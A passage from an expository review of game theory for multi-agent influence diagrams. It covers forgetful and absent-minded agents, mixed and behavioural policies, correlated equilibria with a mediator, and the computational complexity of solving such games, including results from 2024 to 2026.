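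When the coin lands heads, the agent always chooses *a* and follows it with *b* half the time, but when it lands tails, the agent never follows *a* with *b*. A behavioural policy cannot reproduce this pattern, because it must give *b* the same probability after *a* whichever way the coin landed. Behavioural policies are therefore more limited than mixed ones here, but sufficient recall still guarantees an equilibrium in behavioural policies.

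### What a mixed policy assumes

The arrow from C to B_2 means that Bob still knows on game day how his coin toss came out. His equilibrium policy also uses the toss to determine his advance move, so knowing the toss tells him the move he was supposed to have forgotten. Tewolde and colleagues discuss a similar game in which a footballer must choose a direction before the whistle and again before kicking, having forgotten the first choice. They acknowledge that a mixed equilibrium exists but set it aside because it implies a form of memory. Zheng and colleagues likewise warn that players may be unable to carry out a mixed equilibrium.

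How serious this is depends on the agent. Team members can agree on a random seed in advance, even if they cannot communicate afterwards, and Fox and colleagues consider mixed policies natural in that setting. The same could be true of a program that stores a seed but no record of its moves. The assumption is harder to defend for a single agent with a poor memory, which Fox and colleagues think is usually better modelled as randomising at each decision.

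Mixed policies can also be very large. An agent that sees five yes-or-no signals before a yes-or-no decision can face 32 situations, so a behavioural policy needs 32 numbers. But the agent has 2³² pure policies, about 4.3 billion, and a mixed policy may have to assign a probability to each. This worst case does not always arise, since Bob's equilibrium uses only two pure policies.

An equilibrium in mixed policies rules out only gains from switching to another mixed policy, so an absent-minded agent may still gain from a different kind of policy. The driver's mixed equilibrium is to continue at every junction, but she would do better by randomising separately at each one. Absent-minded Bob cannot gain this way, because separate draws can only lose him money when Alice plays 50-50. An agent that can use behavioural mixtures can choose either kind of randomisation, and Lambert and colleagues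 note that an equilibrium always exists when players can use these mixtures.

Lambert and colleagues prefer to keep behavioural policies and weaken the definition of equilibrium. They extend the multiselves approach, in which an agent controls only its present action, to games with several players, and prove that every finite game then has an equilibrium. In one such equilibrium of forgetful Bob's game, Alice and both of Bob's selves toss fair coins. Neither self gains by changing its own rule, because the other will still disagree with it half the time, and Bob averages −0.5. He could do better against this Alice by choosing heads at both decisions, but both selves would have to change together. Lambert and colleagues regard the two approaches as opposite extremes, with mixed policies suited to players who can plan ahead fully and multiselves equilibria to players who cannot commit to any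 later action.

### Threats and subgames

A Nash equilibrium can depend on threats that an agent would not carry out. Game theorists often exclude these equilibria by requiring *subgame perfection*. This means the policies must also form a Nash equilibrium in every part of the game that can be solved on its own, including parts that play never reaches. Fox proves that a MAID with sufficient recall always has a subgame perfect equilibrium in behavioural policies. If any agent lacks sufficient recall, such an equilibrium may not exist, even in mixed policies.

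The counterexample starts from a version of Wichardt's game that resembles forgetful Bob's, except that the penalty for disagreeing moves is 2. In the only equilibrium, as in Bob's game, the forgetful player tosses one coin and makes both moves match it. A third agent chooses whether a signal will show the forgetful player's first move or its opposite, and is rewarded only for making the signal accurate. A fourth agent sees the signal, but not whether it is accurate, and is rewarded for correctly guessing the forgetful player's second move.

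Since the two moves always match, the fourth agent should copy an accurate signal and reverse an inaccurate one. In the original graph, these cases are separate subgames, and a subgame perfect equilibrium needs a best reply in both. But the fourth agent has a single rule and cannot tell the cases apart, so no policy is best in both. An ordinary mixed equilibrium still exists, in which the third agent chooses the accurate signal and the fourth copies it.

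The conflict arises because the subgames come from a graph with no correlation node, where nothing connects the forgetful player's two moves. A signal about one move therefore carries no information about the other, and the third agent's rule is irrelevant to the fourth's. Adding the node gives the two moves a common cause, which makes the third agent's rule relevant. One can then no longer solve the fourth agent's problem separately for each kind of signal.

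## Correlated equilibria and the cost of computing solutions

A mixed policy lets one agent use a single coin toss for all its decisions. Several agents can also share a toss, which correlates their policies. Game theorists picture a trusted mediator who draws a set of pure policies, one per agent, from a publicly known probability distribution and then tells each agent its own policy. If no agent can gain by disobeying, the distribution is a *correlated equilibrium*, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974.

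Fox and colleagues carry this definition over to MAIDs. If κ gives the probability of each set of policies, then for every agent i, every policy π_i that the mediator might recommend and every alternative σ_i,

Σ κ(π_i, π_others) · [EU_i(π_i, π_others) − EU_i(σ_i, π_others)] ≥ 0

where the sum runs over all the policies of the other agents. Agent i does not see the other recommendations, but its own may be a clue to them, and the weights κ take this into account.

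The mediator's draw appears in the graph as a correlation node, like the one for Bob's coin toss, but this node is a chance variable because no agent in the game chooses its distribution. If the recommendations are public, the node has an arrow to every decision. If they are private, each agent sees the draw through an intermediate node that hides the other agents' recommendations. Private recommendations can produce payoffs that are impossible to get by averaging over Nash equilibria.

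In a *MAID correlated equilibrium* (MAID-CE), the mediator still draws complete policies at the start but reveals each recommended action only when the agent reaches that decision. An agent that disobeys gets no further recommendations. The idea comes from a 2008 paper on game trees by Bernhard von Stengel and Françoise Forges. Since agents know less when they decide whether to obey, they have fewer ways to gain by disobeying, so more outcomes are possible in equilibrium.

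Every Nash equilibrium in mixed policies is also an equilibrium of both kinds, so both kinds always exist. In forgetful Bob's game, for instance, the mediator can toss a coin and tell Bob the result when he submits his move and again on game day. Bob doesn't have to remember the first message, because the second always matches it.

### The job market with a mediator

Fox and colleagues compare the two concepts in a new version of the job-market game. Alice is hard-working or lazy with equal probability, and she knows which. She sends Bob one of two signals, neither of which costs her anything. Bob sees the signal but not her temperament, and decides whether to hire her. The payoffs are:

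| Alice's temperament | Bob hires her | Bob rejects her |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-working | Alice 4, Bob 10 | Alice 0, Bob 6 |
| Lazy | Alice 6, Bob 0 | Alice 0, Bob 6 |

Bob therefore wants to hire Alice only if the probability that she is hard-working is at least 60%.

In an ordinary correlated equilibrium, the mediator gives Alice a complete policy, so she knows which signal to send if she is hard-working and which to send if she is lazy. She may also be able to infer something about Bob's policy from her own, and so about how likely each signal is to get her the job. She wants the job whatever her temperament, so she will send the signal with the better chance. If the mediator recommends different signals for the two temperaments, she will obey only if both are equally likely to succeed. A lazy Alice is therefore as likely to be hired as a hard-working one, whether the recommended signals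 are the same or different.

Half of the people Bob hires are therefore lazy, and hiring gives him an average of 5. He could get 6 by ignoring the mediator and rejecting everyone. He has no incentive to deviate only if he never hires, so Alice gets 0 and Bob gets 6 in every correlated equilibrium. Fox reaches the same result by writing out 24 inequalities for the probabilities of the 16 pairs of pure policies and eliminating variables.

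Fox and colleagues add that in all these equilibria Alice sends the same signal whatever her temperament, but their inequalities don't require this. The mediator could toss a coin to decide whether the first signal means "hard-working" or "lazy", with the other signal meaning the opposite. Alice's signal would then always depend on her temperament, but Bob wouldn't know the result of the toss, so he would learn nothing from the signal.

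In a MAID-CE, the mediator can wait to advise Alice until she knows her temperament. It picks one of the two signals at random as a password and reveals it to Alice only if she is hard-working. If she is lazy, it recommends a signal chosen independently of the password. It advises Bob to hire her if her signal matches the password and to reject her otherwise.

A hard-working Alice always matches and gets 4. A lazy Alice matches half the time whichever signal she sends, so she has no reason to disobey, and she gets 3 on average. Alice's expected payoff is therefore (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5.

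Bob sees a match three-quarters of the time, because all hard-working applicants match and half of the lazy ones do. The probability that a matching applicant is hard-working is (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3, so hiring her is worth 20/3, which is more than 6. If the signal doesn't match, Bob knows that she is lazy and rejects her. His expected payoff is

3/4 × 20/3 + 1/4 × 6 = 6.5

Both agents do better than in any ordinary correlated equilibrium. The gain comes from the timing of the recommendations, not from forgetting, since each agent decides only once. If Alice had her full policy from the start, she would know the password even when she was lazy.

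### How hard the questions are

Fox and colleagues also ask how much work it takes to solve a MAID. A problem counts as tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, which computer scientists call polynomial time. The harder problems here fall into the following classes:

- **NP** contains yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a proof of "yes" in polynomial time. In **coNP**, it can check a proof of "no".
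- **PP** contains questions about whether more than half of a possibly enormous set of cases pass a test. Asking whether a probability in a Bayesian network exceeds some threshold is as hard as anything in PP.
- **NP^PP** and **coNP^PP** are like NP and coNP, except that the checker can call on a solver for PP problems.
- **NEXPTIME** allows proofs that are exponentially long and take exponential time to check.
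- **PPAD** contains search problems that always have a solution, because a path through a huge graph must end somewhere. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player payoff table is one of the hardest problems in PPAD.

A problem is *hard* for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for any problem that is hard for one of these classes, and none can exist for NEXPTIME-hard problems.

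| Question | In general | Small treewidth | Other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an agent get more than a given payoff against fixed opponents? | NP^PP-complete | NP-complete | PP-complete if the agent has few decisions, each with few parents |
| Is a given set of policies a Nash equilibrium? | coNP^PP-complete | coNP-complete | Still coNP^PP-hard with sufficient information; coNP-hard without chance variables |
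| Is there a Nash equilibrium in behavioural policies? | NEXPTIME-hard | No separate result | NEXPTIME-complete without chance variables; always "yes" with sufficient recall |

The PP in the first two rows comes from inference. Evaluating even one policy requires computing probabilities in the Bayesian network that the policies create, which can take time exponential in the graph's *treewidth*. To measure treewidth, one links any two parents of the same variable, ignores the direction of the arrows, and adds links until every loop of four or more variables has a link between two that are not neighbours in the loop. Treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group of variables that are all linked to one another, when the added links are chosen to keep that group as small as possible. When treewidth is small, inference is fast and the PP disappears from the table.

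The remaining difficulty is finding a good policy among a vast number of candidates. A yes-or-no decision with three yes-or-no parents has 256 pure rules, so an agent with ten such decisions has 256¹⁰ pure policies. If the agent has only a few decisions, each with few parents, a computer can try every policy. The best-response question is then tractable if the treewidth is also small enough for efficient inference.

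If each decision has few parents, an efficient method for answering the best-response question can also be used to find a best response. A computer can find the highest achievable payoff by asking whether the agent can get more than 10, then, if not, more than 5, and so on. It then tries each rule for the first decision, keeps one that still allows that payoff, and moves on to the next decision.

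With sufficient information, one can find a pure Nash equilibrium for the whole game in polynomial time by solving the decision rules in order, as in the taxi game. Without such an order, even finding an equilibrium in mixed policies is PPAD-hard, because one can write any payoff table as a MAID in which each agent has one decision.

### Saving time with subgames

A MAID can still be quicker to solve than a game tree when its rules depend on one another in cycles, as long as the cycles are small. In *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021) described an algorithm that solves the smallest subgames first, fixes their solutions and works outwards. It converts part of the MAID into a tree only when several rules depend on one another. They argue that this is never slower than solving the equivalent game tree and is often exponentially faster.

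Fox reports an experiment with up to nine agents, who choose heads or tails simultaneously. The first agent gets 1 if everyone chooses heads and 0 otherwise. The others form pairs, and each pair plays matching pennies. In the MAID, each pair is a separate subgame, so the algorithm first finds that the pair's members each choose heads half the time, then that the first agent should choose heads. The game tree has no smaller subgames, so a solver has to solve for all the agents together. With nine agents, solving the tree took about a thousand times as long as solving the MAID, averaged over seven runs.

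This game suits the method unusually well because the pairs don't affect one another. Fox notes that the two representations take about the same time when neither has any subgames. Each agent in the experiment also makes only one decision, so the experiment provides little evidence about how forgetting affects computing time.

### Where the results leave forgetful agents

Restricting treewidth to be small also makes it possible to find a MAID-CE in polynomial time. Fox and colleagues adapt a method that Wan Huang and von Stengel developed for game trees, which turns the problem into a linear program. But their result requires sufficient recall, which already guarantees a Nash equilibrium in behavioural policies. The algorithm therefore doesn't cover agents like the two Bobs, for whom a behavioural equilibrium may not exist.

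The best-response question has a different limitation, because it covers only pure policies. This makes no difference for an agent that is merely forgetful, but the absent-minded driver needs to randomise. With pure policies, the answer to whether she can get more than 1.2 is "no", although she can average 4/3 by randomising. The proof for checking a Nash equilibrium has the same gap. It tests only whether some agent has a better pure policy, so the driver's plan of always continuing would pass.

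Several of the proofs are only sketches, including those for all three rows of the table and for the MAID-CE algorithm. Some of the hardness results rely on partial order games, in which each agent's payoff depends on every decision. A table of such payoffs would be exponentially large, but Fox and colleagues assume elsewhere that the tables are small. Their method for deciding whether an equilibrium exists when there are no chance variables requires the number of policy profiles to be finite. That works for pure policies, but it would miss the 50-50 equilibrium of ordinary matching pennies. The NEXPTIME results in particular need a fuller proof.

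### Ordinary correlated equilibria since 2023

When Fox and colleagues wrote their paper, nobody knew whether one could find an ordinary correlated equilibrium of a game tree in polynomial time. For a payoff table, one can find it by solving a linear program of manageable size. In a tree, a player can have exponentially many pure policies, and each pair of them adds a constraint to the program.

Researchers have since made progress on easier versions of the problem. Algorithms from 2024 find approximate correlated equilibria in polynomial time for any fixed margin of error, but their running time grows exponentially as the margin shrinks. In 2025, Constantinos Daskalakis and colleagues showed how to efficiently compute *linear* correlated equilibria, in which no player can gain by applying a linear transformation to the recommended strategies. These equilibria meet all the conditions of von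 Stengel and Forges's concept and some further ones, but players may still gain by deviating in nonlinear ways.

Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) found evidence that the full problem is hard. In *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, they proved that finding an approximate correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard in some two-player games with continuous strategies. The result applies when the margin of error is small enough and the mediator's lottery can include only a limited number of strategy combinations. It does not cover game trees, for which they list the problem as open.

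Players can approach a correlated equilibrium by playing repeatedly and reducing their *swap regret*, the average amount they would have gained by consistently replacing each strategy with another. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that in game trees, a learner may need exponentially many rounds to make this regret small, even with unlimited computing power. This kind of learning is therefore not a fast general way to find an accurate equilibrium, but computing one directly might still be fast.

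In November, Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026) proved in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* that finding a normal-form correlated equilibrium is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium of a payoff table. They used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to help derive the results. Their proof covers game trees with perfect recall and any number of players. The two-player case was already known, because an exact Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium and finding one is in PPAD. With three or more players, an exact Nash equilibrium may require irrational probabilities, so they needed a different argument.

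The method starts from a very accurate approximation to a Nash equilibrium and treats it as a lottery over combinations of pure policies. This lottery could contain exponentially many combinations, so the method replaces it with a much smaller one that leaves every player's gain from disobeying unchanged. A linear program then adjusts the probabilities to remove the remaining error. For a tree with N endpoints, the final lottery contains at most 1 + N(N − 1) combinations.

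Cheval and colleagues also proved that the problem is PPAD-complete, even for two players, if the lottery must stay within certain limits of roughly this size. Without such a limit, a polynomial-time algorithm remains possible. Finding a good correlated equilibrium is much harder. In an earlier 2026 paper, the same researchers showed that deciding whether the players' total payoff can exceed a given threshold is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Horn then strengthened this to EXPTIME-hardness, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm.

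These results do not settle the question for MAIDs with imperfect recall. The new algorithm assumes perfect recall, and its running time is measured against the size of the tree, which can be exponentially larger than the MAID.

### Algorithms for imperfect recall

Research on game trees with imperfect recall has focused mainly on behavioural policies. Under these policies, an agent's expected payoff is a polynomial in its action probabilities, like the driver's (1 − p)(1 + 3p). Tewolde and his co-authors used this connection to show that finding the best plan is NP-hard even for a single agent. Finding an approximate causal multiselves equilibrium is easier, because such an equilibrium corresponds to a point where small adjustments no longer help.

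For games with several players, Tewolde and colleagues showed that deciding whether even an approximate Nash equilibrium exists is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. The class Σ₂ᴾ covers questions of the form "is there a choice such that every reply to it fails?", which fits the definition of an equilibrium. It is contained in NEXPTIME, the class Fox and colleagues arrived at for MAIDs. The two results measure complexity relative to different input sizes, because a game tree lists every position explicitly, while a MAID may describe the same game in far less space.

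In February 2026, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues tested algorithms on a collection of single-agent problems that includes their privacy and safety-testing examples. Regret matching, which favours actions that would have done better so far, usually beat standard gradient methods, often by orders of magnitude. Poker programs already use methods from this family. But on problems with imperfect recall, these methods search for a policy that small changes cannot improve, so they may miss a much better one.

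Zheng and colleagues look for the best policy overall by replacing the original problem with a series of larger but better-behaved ones, whose solutions approach the optimum. For a single agent that is forgetful but not absent-minded, the series reaches the optimum after a finite number of steps. They also identify a class of single-agent games with suitably concave payoffs in which the first step is enough.

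Another approach works for teams that can share a random seed. It treats the team as a single coordinator who knows only what every member knows and tells each member how to respond to its private information. The coordinator has perfect recall, so standard algorithms apply. The problem is still hard because the number of possible instructions grows exponentially with the amount of information the members don't share.
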